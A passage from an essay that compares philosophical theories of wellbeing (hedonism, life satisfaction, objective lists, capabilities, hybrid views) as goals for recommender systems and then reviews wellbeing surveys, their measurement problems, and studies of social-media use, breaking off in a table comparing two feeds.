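| Autonomy | Nearest item is practical reasonableness | Left open | Yes | Yes, by widening or narrowing people's options |
| Beauty | Yes | Left open | Only as a kind of knowledge | Yes, by showing art or playing music |
| Play | Yes | No | No | Yes for games and joking, doubtful for watching |
| Life and health | Yes | No | No | Yes, through sleep and health information |
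| Self-respect | No | Yes | No | Yes, for example through abuse or comparison with others |
| Virtue | No | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Religion | Yes | No | No | Slightly |

Friendship is the only item on all three lists. Some of the other differences are smaller than they look. Fletcher suggests that knowledge may be good for people only when it achieves a goal or exercises a virtue, in which case listing it separately would count the same benefit twice. A recommender could make that mistake by rewarding a physics lecture once for knowledge and again for achievement.

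Hooker argues that friendship is a separate good, not just a kind of achievement. He assumes that each good benefits a person less the more of it they already have. If friendship were a kind of achievement, a first friend would add little to the life of someone with many achievements, but in fact a first friend would add a great deal.

Hooker leaves living a morally good life off his list because of what he calls the sympathy test. We feel sorry for people who have no friends or pleasures, but not for people merely because they behave badly. He recognises that blame might get in the way of sympathy, but people can feel sorry for someone they blame, including themselves. His conclusion is tentative, and he still counts a morally good life as a significant achievement.

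The last column shows a practical difficulty with any of these lists. A feed can produce pleasure almost at once, but most achievement and much of friendship happen away from the screen, so even a platform that sincerely adopted Hooker's list would probably find pleasure the easiest item to improve. Stray and colleagues include several similar goods in their table of values for recommenders. They suggest, for instance, that platforms should provide accurate health information, avoid encouraging unhealthy amounts of use and help people reach their potential. These are aims for platforms, not a theory of wellbeing, and some overlap, since the table's entry for wellbeing covers many of the others.

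### Hedonism

Fletcher argues that hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain, is an objective-list theory with one item on its list, although philosophers usually contrast the two. He imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, hedonism implies that it is good for him, although he doesn't want it. So hedonists, like other list theorists, can disagree with a person about what is good for them.

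A designer who wanted to maximise pleasure would need to know what pleasure is. Parfit denies that it is one distinctive feeling, since quenching a thirst, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy don't feel alike in any way. On what he calls Preference-Hedonism, an experience is better for someone the more they want it while having it. He cites Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking clearly in agony to being happily confused. On this view, a harrowing documentary could be better for someone than a funny clip that made them smile more.

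According to hedonism, a person's wellbeing depends only on how their life feels from the inside. Hooker describes an amateur detective who spends her last five years on a case and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. On this view, her mistake did not make her life any worse. The same goes for the dating-app user who never finds out that the admirer was fake.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, can simulate any life, so someone who plugs in could have the most pleasant experiences possible. Many people reject hedonism because they think such a life would not be very good for the person living it. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant points out that the objection applies to any theory on which only states of mind matter, because the machine could produce those too. He is sympathetic to hedonism, though he does not argue for it. He finds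 it odd to say that pain is bad for people only because it makes them think less well of their lives.

### Life satisfaction and its relation to desire

Social scientists often prefer to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives overall. Life-satisfaction theory goes further and holds that wellbeing consists in this judgement. Its appeal is that people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. Plant gives the example of a struggling painter who would be happier as an accountant but firmly believes that painting makes for a better life. Life-satisfaction theory implies that the painter is right, while a hedonist has to say that the painter would be better off as an accountant.

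Plant argues that the life satisfaction theory of wellbeing is a form of desire theory. He compares it with Parfit's Global theory, which counts only a person's preferences about their life, or some part of it, taken as a whole. Plant reasons that to judge how their life is going overall, a person has to compare how it is going with how they want it to go. He concludes that being satisfied with one's life is the same thing as having one's global desires fulfilled.

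The philosopher Dan Haybron distinguishes life-satisfaction theories from desire theories by saying that satisfaction is a state of mind, while a desire can be fulfilled without the person knowing. Plant replies that both theories have versions that depend only on the person's state of mind and versions that also depend on the facts. Some desire theorists count only the desires that people believe have been fulfilled, and L. W. Sumner, a leading defender of life-satisfaction theory, requires the person's satisfaction to rest on correct information.

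That reply works, but there may be another gap, between the standard by which people judge their lives and what they want. Someone might believe that a life of religious devotion would be best for them and have no wish to live it. Plant thinks that working out what one truly wants already involves this kind of evaluation, which narrows the gap but doesn't clearly close it.

Plant also raises two objections to both theories. If my judgement settles how well my life is going, I can make my life go perfectly by deciding that it does. A platform could exploit this by showing people videos that persuade them their lives are already wonderful, while changing nothing else. Sumner could answer that satisfaction counts only if it is informed and free from manipulation, which would exclude most such campaigns. But Plant argues that a well-informed person could still decide, without any pressure, that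 their life is perfect because Paris is the capital of France. To rule this out, a theorist would have to restrict which reasons count, and then people's own judgements would no longer settle how well their lives are going.

Plant also objects that many creatures can't judge their lives as a whole. Setting a dog on fire is obviously bad for the dog, but on this theory the dog has no wellbeing to lose. Similarly, toddlers can be frightened or delighted by videos but can hardly assess how their lives are going, so a video service can't use the theory to tell what is good for them.

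### Capabilities

On a list theory, wellbeing depends on the goods people actually have. In their capability approach, Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also consider which goods people could have. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, distinguish functionings from capabilities. Functionings are the things a person actually does or is, such as taking part in a strike or being well nourished. Capabilities are the functionings a person has a real opportunity to choose. For example, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the first has a real opportunity to eat.

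The capability approach began as a way to assess policies and institutions, so it isn't strictly a rival account of what makes a life go well. It still needs something like a list, because not every opportunity is worth having. Ratti and Graves give the example of the opportunity to become a hitman. Nussbaum names ten central capabilities, including affiliation, which concerns relationships with other people. She holds that governments should secure a threshold level of each capability for everyone, though Ratti and Graves find it unclear where the threshold lies.

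Whether someone can turn a resource into a functioning depends on what Sen's followers call conversion factors. A bicycle greatly extends what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does little for someone in a desert. Cycle paths are an environmental factor. Other factors are personal, such as being able to read, or social, such as norms about what girls may do. A large catalogue therefore does not by itself give a recommender's users many real options. A setting that turns off recommendations adds little to users' capabilities if it is five menus deep. Showing advertisements for supervisors' jobs to the cleaner who never sees them would help her only if employers would consider her.

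Ratti and Graves also describe how technology can change people's idea of what a capability is, an effect that is harder to assess. Social media, for example, has been changing how people think about relationships. If users come to regard exchanging likes as friendship, a platform could seem to have expanded their capability for affiliation when it had mainly changed what they mean by affiliation.

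### Goods that count only with the right attitude

Parfit ends his appendix with a theory that combines elements of hedonism and objective lists. It holds that what is good for people is to have knowledge, love and the like while strongly wanting them. Hedonists often argue that if knowledge has no value for someone who neither enjoys it nor wants it to continue, all the value lies in the enjoyment. Parfit replies that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose that understanding without enjoyment is worth 0 to a person, and enjoying something worthless is also worth 0. Understanding something and enjoying it could still be worth 10.

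Joseph Raz defends a related view, on which wellbeing consists in the successful and whole-hearted pursuit of worthwhile goals. Hooker agrees that this describes the best life, but thinks that its parts also have some value separately. If Ajay starts to have a drink he enjoys each night before bed, he seems slightly better off, even though the drink has nothing to do with his goals. Hooker also imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years before she comes to see it as a blessing. If she is right, the relationship was already doing her good while she resented it.

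A central dispute about hybrid accounts is how much the person's own attitude matters. Ronald Dworkin thought that nothing could make a life better in itself unless the person endorsed it, so the love of others does not in itself improve the life of a misanthrope who considers it worthless. Richard Arneson, who once held a preference theory, now rejects any such requirement. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) sets out his main counterexample. Samantha has written an excellent poem, but she denies that it adds anything to her life because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. It is hard to believe that her achievement loses its value because she accepted a bad theory.

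Arneson agrees that Samantha would be even better off if she appreciated the poem. This fits a weaker view that Thomas Hurka distinguishes from Dworkin's, on which a good can have some value for a person without their endorsement, but not its full value. The weaker view handles both Samantha and the resented relationship better. But it also means that people can benefit from things they reject, which is what many find objectionable about objective lists.

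### Arbitrariness and alienation

One might ask why friendship is on the list and stamp collecting is not. Fletcher answers that explanations have to end somewhere in every theory. Hedonists have no deeper explanation for why pleasure is good for people, and preference theorists have none for why it is good for people to get what they want. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which list is correct. Hooker and Fletcher use similar tests and still disagree about knowledge and virtue.

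In 2011 Finnis revised his own list, replacing play with excellence in performance for its own sake, whether in work or play. NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* gives a later list, from Finnis and two colleagues, that includes marriage and inner harmony. These changes are a reason not to build a product around one philosopher's list as if it were settled. They don't prove that the lists are arbitrary, since people also revise theories about something real.

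People who agree on a list still need a way to compare the goods on it. Heathwood notes in the survey "Welfare" that a complete theory would need principles for doing this, and Fletcher explicitly leaves open how important each of his six items is. A list alone therefore doesn't determine whether a recommender should rank a chemistry lesson above a friend's holiday photographs.

Peter Railton, whose account of informed desires also requires a good to appeal to the person, thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar point against list theories, which seem to allow that something could benefit a person even if it doesn't appeal to them at all.

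Fletcher designed his list to meet this objection. Each item on it consists partly of a favourable attitude. Nobody can have a friend without feeling affection, or achieve something without having aimed at it. So a person whose life was high in all six goods could not be indifferent to it. Fletcher thinks this captures what is attractive about desire theories, without implying that everything a person wants is good for them.

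This reply only partly succeeds, because a person can have the attitude that a good requires and still reject the good itself. In another of Arneson's cases, Samantha loves someone who loves her back, but her Stoic philosophy has convinced her that such attachments make a life worse. She has the affection that Fletcher's list requires, but she doesn't endorse the relationship. Fletcher's list also avoids alienation partly by leaving out goods such as health, which is good even for people who never think about it. A designer who wanted to include health would need another answer to Railton.

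### Paternalism and the value of autonomy

If people can be wrong about their own good, a platform or a government might feel entitled to correct them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether it is permissible to disregard someone's preferences because they don't match what is objectively valuable. Fletcher's answer is that a list theory is only a claim about what is good for people, and it doesn't follow that anyone may force those things on them. This is correct, so a list theorist can oppose paternalism on other grounds, such as a right to run one's own life. But list theorists who reject such a right, or think it easily outweighed, need a different argument against paternalism.

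Arneson accepts that it can be right in principle to restrict competent adults for their own good. He thinks opposition to paternalism favours "good choosers", who would gain little from restrictions, over people who choose badly and often end up worse off. He gives three reasons for restraint: laws are blunt, singling out bad choosers stigmatises them, and interference always takes away some autonomy, which is also on his list of goods.

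This last reply treats autonomy as one good to be weighed against others. Suppose that blocking a video app after 10 p.m. would take away 3 units of someone's autonomy and add 2 units to their health. The block would be bad for them overall. If it added 4 units to their health, it would be good for them, and their objection would count only as part of the 3 units of lost autonomy. So including autonomy on the list makes paternalism harder to justify, but it does not give people a veto.

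*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* makes a different criticism, that by including autonomy, Arneson brings back the attitudes he had excluded from his theory of wellbeing. He defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals that one has adopted after reflective scrutiny, so a person's own endorsement is part of it. Raz can avoid this difficulty because he defines autonomy by mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence.

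The charge of inconsistency seems too strong. On Fletcher's account, affection is part of friendship, but it doesn't follow that people must feel affection for knowledge before it can benefit them. Similarly, endorsement can be part of autonomy without being a condition on every other good. The paper dismisses this difference as merely formal, but it determines whether people can benefit from something they don't endorse. They can if the lack of endorsement only makes them less autonomous, but not if endorsement is a condition on every good. The paper is more convincing when it argues that Arneson's theory sets no principled limit on paternalism.

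Its own proposal, conditional objectivism, does provide one. Something on the list counts as good for a person, even if they don't want it or care about it, unless they would reject it after informed and undistorted reflection. Samantha's poem still counts, because her reason for dismissing it would not hold up under such reflection. But the list could not justify pushing marriage on someone who has thought carefully about it and concluded that it has no place in their life.

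This is an attractive compromise, but it depends on telling rational rejections from irrational ones. The paper requires only that the reflection be well informed and free from cognitive distortion, not that it reach the right answer, and accepts that many cases will be unclear. Recommenders add another kind of unclear case. If someone dismisses friendship after a year of videos that ridicule it, a platform should not treat the dismissal as a considered judgement just because the person can now defend it.

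Arneson's practical reasons for restraint also apply differently to a recommender. It can treat each person differently, so it need not be as blunt as a law or publicly label anyone a bad chooser. But an adjustment to one person's feed is harder to notice or contest than a law.

### A viewer who enjoys trivial videos

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) presents a hypothetical case in which designers have to choose what their product should optimise, and connects their choice to theories of the good life. Suppose one of their users, Maya, watches three hours of pranks and pet videos every evening. She enjoys them, and on reflection she thinks this is a good way to spend her evenings. She hasn't fallen for clickbait and isn't trying to stop, so a preference theorist has no obvious reason to change her feed.

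A hedonist would have the recommender keep showing Maya the videos unless something else would give her more pleasure over her life as a whole, which might be an earlier night if staying up makes her miserable at work the next day. Some hedonists give certain pleasures more weight, and they might want the recommender to add better comedy. On life-satisfaction theory, the recommender should leave Maya's evenings alone as long as they fit her idea of how her life should go. Concert listings might even harm her if all they did was make her less satisfied with a life she had been happy with.

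List theorists would disagree about how good the videos are for Maya. Hooker counts innocent pleasure as good even when its source is trivial, so for him the videos do her some good. But he also thinks that extra pleasure matters less to someone who already has plenty, and he allows that no amount of passive pleasure may be worth a significant loss of friendship or achievement. A recommender that followed Hooker would keep some of the videos and replace others with things that might lead to the goods she lacks. On Finnis's list, the videos do not obviously count as play, which he describes as engaging in a performance for its own sake. Tollefsen argues that even a child's tea party with an imaginary friend can be an excellent performance, so a performance can be very simple, but Maya is only watching. A recommender that followed Finnis might encourage her to make a video of her own or swap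 jokes with a friend.

On a capabilities account, what matters is whether she could easily do something else. The recommender should regularly offer her real alternatives, such as a nearby choir that takes beginners, and make it easy to stop watching. If she turns the alternatives down, there is no reason to take the videos away.

Maya's three hours of videos can count for least under hybrid theories. In the version Parfit describes, enjoying something worthless has no value, so watching the videos adds nothing to her wellbeing unless they have some beauty or wit. The recommender should then look for worthwhile things she would also enjoy, since lectures she hates would be just as useless to her. Raz might be more lenient, because he thinks passive pleasures can contribute to the wellbeing of someone who deliberately makes room for them, as a flower lover does for flowers, though only because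 they contribute to the success of things the person has set out to do.

Conditional objectivism would permit the recommender to suggest the choir, because Maya can like pet videos without rejecting music or company. If she had seriously considered such things and decided that they meant nothing to her, the recommender could no longer justify the suggestions as being for her good. For Hooker, the value of the suggestion would depend on what else is in her life. A friend from the choir would benefit her a great deal if she had no friends and less if she already had many, but her viewing history could be the same in both cases.

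## What wellbeing surveys measure and what users report about feeds

A platform can't tell from Maya's viewing history whether she has friends, but it could ask her. Psychologists and health researchers have written many such questions, which a platform could borrow if it wanted to rank posts by more than engagement. Some cover the past fortnight, others a whole life or a single app.

### Five instruments and the theories they fit

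The WHO-5 is a survey of recent mood, energy and interest in daily life. The World Health Organization's European office first presented it in 1998, in a project on measuring wellbeing in primary care, according to *World Health Organization Five Well-being Index overview*. Respondents rate how often each of five statements, such as "I have felt calm and relaxed" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested", was true of them over the past two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The sum of the answers is multiplied by 4 to give a score from 0 to 100, so someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 2 and 4 scores 14 × 4 = 56. According to *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a score below 50 suggests poor emotional wellbeing, and a change of 10 points counts as clinically relevant.

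WHO (2024) describes the top score as the best possible quality of life, but five answers about mood and energy are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Hedonism is the theory of wellbeing that best fits the survey. The fit is imperfect because hedonists also count pain and distress, which the survey's five statements, all positive, don't directly cover.

The psychologist Ed Diener and three colleagues published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985. It also has five statements, such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". People rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so the total runs from 5 to 35, with 20 as the neutral point. The scale suits life-satisfaction theory. But people who agree with another of its statements, "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life", are close to saying that their global desires have come true. That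 gives some support to Plant's view that the two theories are really one. The struggling painter who would be happier as an accountant might score well on this scale and badly on the WHO-5.

Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, divides flourishing into six domains, which *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists as happiness (including life satisfaction), physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. The first five are ends in themselves, and financial security is a means to them. VanderWeele's 2017 questionnaire has two items for each domain, each answered from 0 to 10, so the maximum score is 100 for the first five domains and 120 for all six. The items include "I understand my purpose in life" and "I am content with my friendships and relationships".

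This questionnaire is the closest to an objective list, but it records people's opinions about the listed items. The dating-app user with the fake admirer would be content with the relationship and would score well. People may also overrate their own character. Ruan and colleagues propose combining surveys with behavioural and administrative records, which could catch some of these mistakes.

IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, not a questionnaire, for assessing how AI systems affect wellbeing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which sets technical standards, published it for developers in 2020. It sorts existing indicators into twelve domains, including health, education, work, community, government and the environment. Developers choose the relevant indicators, collect data over time and show the results side by side on a dashboard. Many of the indicators describe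 conditions that give people real opportunities, so the capability approach is probably the closest match, although the domains also include mood and life satisfaction. Stray and colleagues used IEEE's metrics as one of four starting points for their list of values for recommenders. Much of the dashboard would be irrelevant to a music service, which has little influence over local government, for example.

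The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), or Neely index, is a survey of good and bad experiences on named social media platforms. The Neely Center is part of the University of Southern California's business school. Motyl, in *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, gives the wording of its four main questions, which cover the past 28 days. For each platform they use, people report whether they:

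- experienced a meaningful connection with others;
- learned something useful, or something that helped them understand an important matter;
- witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively;
- saw content they would consider bad for the world, such as misleading or hateful posts.

A platform's score on each question is the percentage of its users who report the experience. Someone who saw one hateful post therefore counts the same as someone who saw a hundred.

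No single theory fits all four questions. The questions about connection and learning correspond to friendship and knowledge on an objective list. The question about negative effects lets respondents decide what counts as a harm. The last question is about whether a post is bad for the world, rather than about the respondent's own wellbeing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, from an experiment with alternative feeds, groups the questions in a similar way. It counts connection and negative effects as measures of wellbeing, and the other two as measures of information.

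### Choosing a measure involves a value judgement

If a platform cites a rise in WHO-5 scores as evidence that its new ranking has improved users' wellbeing, its claim also depends on the judgement that mood and energy are what matter. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims, meaning empirical hypotheses in which at least one term is defined in a way that presupposes a value judgement. More data can test how much the scores rose, but not whether a good mood is the right thing to aim for.

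Psychologists test whether their questionnaires are valid, for example by checking that answers to the different questions correlate. The WHO-5 usually does well on this test. That is good evidence that its five questions measure the same thing, but it doesn't show that the thing is wellbeing. Answers to questions about how wealthy and admired someone is might also correlate.

It is also a judgement to let each person decide what matters and ask only how satisfied they are, and hedonists and list theorists both reject it. Alexandrova wants researchers to state their value assumptions openly, find out whether they are controversial, and consult the people whose wellbeing they measure. She doesn't conclude that a science of wellbeing can't be objective. She also argues that different settings may need different measures, so a video app for children and a professional network need not share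 one.

Her advice is harder to follow inside a company than in a university. A platform that can choose among five measures after seeing the results has an incentive to choose the one that makes its current ranking look best. Announcing the measure before the test would help prevent this, but the company would still be making the value judgement for its users.

### Scale use, adaptation and missing answers

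People use answer scales differently. A cautious person might only ever answer 2 or 3 on a WHO-5 question, so an improvement that moves them from the bottom of their range to the top adds 4 points to their score. The same improvement might move a more expressive person from 1 to 4, which adds 12 points. Comparing people with their own earlier answers lets a platform cancel out a constant tendency to answer high or low, but not this difference in range.

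Comparisons between groups are riskier. In 2004 the political scientist Gary King and colleagues reported that people in China rated their say in government higher than people in Mexico did, although Mexican voters had recently removed a ruling party and Chinese voters could not. The researchers had also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people. When they used those ratings to adjust for how each person used the scale, the order of the two countries reversed. A platform could include similar descriptions in its surveys, but the surveys would be longer.

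Adaptation causes a different difficulty. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the others rated theirs at 3.82, a very small difference. A group of 29 people paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96, lower than the others but above the middle of the scale. Later studies that tracked individuals over time found that adaptation to disability is often far from complete.

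The winners may have felt no better than before, in which case a hedonist would accept the result. Or they may have felt better but judged their happiness by a higher standard, in which case the survey missed a benefit. Their answers would be the same either way. Similarly, people who have spent years with a hostile feed may report few bad experiences because they have stopped minding the hostility or because they no longer think it worth reporting. A low standard can hide a great deal, as it did for the Singur widows, who rarely described their health as poor.

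Many people don't answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. If half of an app's 100,000 users are satisfied with it, and 3 per cent of the satisfied users answer a survey but only 1 per cent of the dissatisfied ones do, there will be 1,500 satisfied answers and 500 dissatisfied ones. The survey result will be that 75 per cent of users are satisfied. Sending the survey to more people would produce the same wrong percentage with a smaller margin of error. The survey also misses people who disliked the app enough to leave.

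### Whole lives and single sessions

It is hard for one feed to change how people answer questions about their whole lives. Suppose a new ranking stops encouraging people to scroll late at night, and as a result one user in five moves up one step on the WHO-5 statement about waking up rested. The average score rises by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points out of 100. If individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, an experiment would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. A large platform has that many users, but it would have to persuade them all to answer. It also couldn't tell from the survey which posts had caused the rise.

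Answers to narrower questions should change more easily. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) uses the Neely questions but covers two weeks instead of 28 days and includes "Not sure" as an answer. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), which aims to measure whether people make fortunate discoveries online, covers a single session. Respondents rate how the session felt on five-point scales between opposites such as "empty" and "meaningful".

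Some of its pairs are not really opposites. In one, people rate the content they saw on a scale from "toxic" to "helpful", but they could easily see a cruel argument and a useful recipe in the same ten minutes. The Neely index handles this better because it has separate questions for good and bad experiences. Neither would show that someone had pleasant sessions but lost touch with their friends over a year. A platform would still need to ask about the person's life to find that out.

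### What users say about the platforms they use

The Neely Center surveys the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative panel of American adults. The first wave, in spring 2023, had 1,965 respondents. Motyl analyses six waves, the last of which ended in January 2025. In that wave, 33 per cent of X's users had seen something they considered bad for the world, the highest rate of any service in the survey. Facebook came next, with 25 per cent. No service's rate had changed significantly since 2023.

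The ranking of services depends heavily on the question. YouTube ranked highest for learning, with 50.9 per cent of its users reporting that they had learned something useful or important, and Reddit was statistically tied with it. Yet both were among the five services whose users were least likely to report a meaningful connection. Users of WhatsApp, FaceTime and text messaging were the most likely to report one, and a majority of each service's users did. Pinterest had the lowest rate of negative personal experiences but was also among the five weakest for connection.

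People go to WhatsApp to talk to friends and to YouTube to watch videos, so the two services would probably differ on the question about meaningful connection however YouTube ranked its videos. Higher scores for messaging services, which mostly show people what their friends send them, therefore don't establish that ranked feeds prevent meaningful connection. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. X lost more than a quarter of its monthly American users during the period, and if the people who left were those with the worst experiences, its results would improve even if the feed stayed the same.

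In January 2026, the Neely Center (2026) announced a five-year, $4 million research initiative that will fund its indices and other work. It is also starting a partnership with Stanford and New York University to measure effects on young people, whom a panel of adults does not cover.

Other polls suggest that people often use platforms they don't much like. In the Angus Reid Institute's *The State of Social* (2026), 71 per cent of Canadians used Facebook every week, but 50 per cent had a positive view of it. Fewer used YouTube every week, 61 per cent, but 80 per cent had a positive view of it. In the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Polling Shows Half of Adults Have Cut Back on Social Media* (2025), 32 per cent of Americans thought social media did their own mental health more harm than good, 24 per cent thought the reverse and 44 per cent were neutral. To answer this question well,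 respondents would have to know how they would have felt without social media.

People may also misjudge what is online. About half of the 1,000 Americans in Verasight's *Many Americans say a sizable share of their social feed is negative* said that at least half of what they saw was negative or distressing. But most of the 1,090 American adults surveyed by Angela Lee, Eric Neumann and colleagues greatly overestimated how many users post abuse or false information, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans vastly overestimate how toxic social media really is, study finds* (2025). Both findings can be true, because a small number of hostile users can fill a large part of a feed if they post a lot and the ranking favours them.

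Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, reviews evidence that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to give it up. He argues that many people use it because others do, and would be better off if everyone used it less. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in the *Executive summary* of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, mention a sample of American college students, most of whom wished the platforms didn't exist. A ranking objective has no obvious way to include this wish. A student who quits alone loses touch with everyone who stays, so a student can reasonably keep using an app while wishing it didn't exist.

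The same report finds that young people who spend seven hours or more a day on social media have much lower wellbeing than those who spend less than an hour. For girls in Western Europe the gap is almost one point out of 10, nearly twice as large as for girls elsewhere. Huang, Rojas and colleagues (2026) find that in Latin America, platforms with algorithmic feeds and influencers are more likely to have a negative link with life satisfaction than platforms that mainly help people communicate. This fits the Neely results and has the same weakness, because people choose the two kinds of platform for different reasons.

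### What young adults say they want from a news feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* compares what people do in a feed with what they say should be in one. The researchers recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 online in late 2024. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same types, and each divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The posts came from both reliable and unreliable sources.

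Participants gave significantly more coins to the reliable sources but did not react to them significantly more often. The researchers counted someone as having a gap if they reacted to a low-quality post and then gave that type of content one coin or less. Of the 38 people who reached this test, 34 had a gap, but the test was easy to meet. Dividing ten coins equally among eight posts would give each one 1.25, so a single coin is a weak sign of dislike. The researchers interviewed only people with a gap, and the final sample was 20.

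In the interviews, participants chose one of three imaginary users, such as a young conservative, and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared each feed with one that ranked the posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. They measured similarity with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to agreement near the top of the two lists. The participants' feeds were less similar to the engagement feed than randomly ordered feeds were, by 0.67 standard deviations.

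Participants mentioned accuracy and balance most often in their explanations. Eleven mentioned accuracy, while only five mentioned entertainment. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, and ended up with something like the engagement feed. This is a problem for any system that relies on stated preferences, because these participants couldn't recognise what they said they wanted.

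The study carefully examines how a few people reason, but it can't show how common the gap is. Building a feed for an imaginary person reduces the temptation to look virtuous, but people may want better news for others than they would enjoy themselves. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, whereas real ones are personalised. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether anyone would be better off with the feeds participants made.

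### How people felt when they had used Twitter

Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht measured something closer to wellbeing in *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (2024). They used experience sampling, in which people answer short surveys during their ordinary day instead of recalling how they felt weeks ago. Between March and June 2021, American Twitter users received five surveys a day for a week. Of the 404 people who joined, 252 answered enough surveys, and with enough care, to be included in the analysis. They completed 6,218 surveys in total, an average of about 25 out of 35 each. In roughly a quarter of these surveys, they reported having used Twitter in the previous half hour.

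The wellbeing score was a person's average rating of two positive feelings minus their average rating of four negative ones, so it measured hedonic wellbeing. Outrage was the sum of anger, disgust and repulsion. For belonging, participants rated whether they felt part of a community and felt valued in it. Polarisation was the difference between their warmth towards Democrats and their warmth towards Republicans.

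The main analysis compares each person's answers when they had just used Twitter with their answers when they had not. It adjusts for their answers and Twitter use in the previous survey. Values in the table are in standard deviations, and each interval contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right.

| Outcome | Difference when the person had used Twitter | 95% interval |
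|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.10 | −0.15 to −0.04 |
| Belonging | +0.11 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Outrage | +0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Boredom | +0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Polarisation | +0.03 | 0.00 to 0.06 |

Wellbeing was 0.15 standard deviations higher when people had just spoken to someone in person, and lower by about two-thirds as much when they had used Twitter. These are averages, and many participants felt better when they had used Twitter.

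Wellbeing and belonging moved in opposite directions, so whether Twitter use went with a better or worse half hour depends on how much weight each gets, which illustrates Alexandrova's point. If the researchers had included belonging in their wellbeing score, as a list theorist might, the headline result could have been close to zero. The outrage and wellbeing results also overlap, because a rise in anger increases the outrage score and reduces the wellbeing score.

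What people did on Twitter seemed to matter. Scrolling was associated with slightly lower wellbeing (−0.08), using Twitter to escape from stress with much lower wellbeing (−0.25), and replying to people with more belonging (+0.23). These results are more tentative because Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues abandoned the hypotheses they had preregistered before collecting the data and explored the data instead. They examined eight activities and five reasons for using Twitter against four outcomes. That makes 52 possible within-person links alone, and a few could look substantial by chance.

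### What these designs can't show about cause

Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between them, such as personality or a habit of giving high ratings, but not the effects of things that change during the day. A bad meeting could lower someone's mood and also send them to Twitter, and if this happened often, it would produce the link with escapism. The questions about feelings and about Twitter also covered the same half hour, so the answers don't show which came first.

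Differences between people are harder still to interpret. Participants who used Twitter more were lonelier, by 0.42 standard deviations, but people were no lonelier than usual when they had just used it. Loneliness may lead people to use Twitter, or Twitter may make people lonelier too slowly for a week of surveys to detect. The sample also included only current users, so it missed anyone Twitter had made miserable enough to leave, which could make Twitter's effects look milder than they were.

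Confounding can hide harm as well as exaggerate it. Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy (2026) studied internet use and wellbeing in 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024. An ordinary regression showed no significant harm. They then used local internet speed as an instrument, a source of differences in internet use that should be unrelated to people's other reasons for going online, and found that more internet use was associated with significantly lower wellbeing. This method assumes that connection speed affects wellbeing only through internet use. That may not hold, because places with fast connections may also differ in jobs, housing and how isolated people are.

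Even if these estimates are right about cause, they measure the effect of using Twitter or the internet, whereas a ranking objective changes only what people see while they are there. The average effect of an hour on Twitter depends on the ranking, but also on the news that day, the behaviour of other users and what the person would otherwise have been doing. Whatever the ranking, an hour on Twitter could leave someone feeling worse than an hour with friends or better than an hour alone.

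## Combining several dimensions of wellbeing into one ranking

People who had just used Twitter tended to be in a worse mood but to feel a stronger sense of belonging. Researchers can publish both results and leave readers to weigh them, and governments can report national wellbeing in the same way. In 2026 the United Nations' High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of separate indicators with no overall index. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) attributes this choice to the difficulty of combining different kinds of dimensions without arbitrary weights.

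A recommender has to put one post above another, so it can't just report a separate score for each dimension of wellbeing. If one post would do more for someone's mood and another would do more for their understanding, either order treats one gain as worth more than the other. An aggregation rule is a formula that combines scores on several dimensions into one ranking. A hedonist only has to weigh pleasure against pain, but anyone who thinks wellbeing includes other goods needs such a rule.

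### Two feeds and several rules

Suppose a designer can give someone feed A or feed B and has scored each from 0 to 1 on three dimensions. The lower rows of the table show the results of applying different rules to these scores.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | 0.9 | 0.55 |
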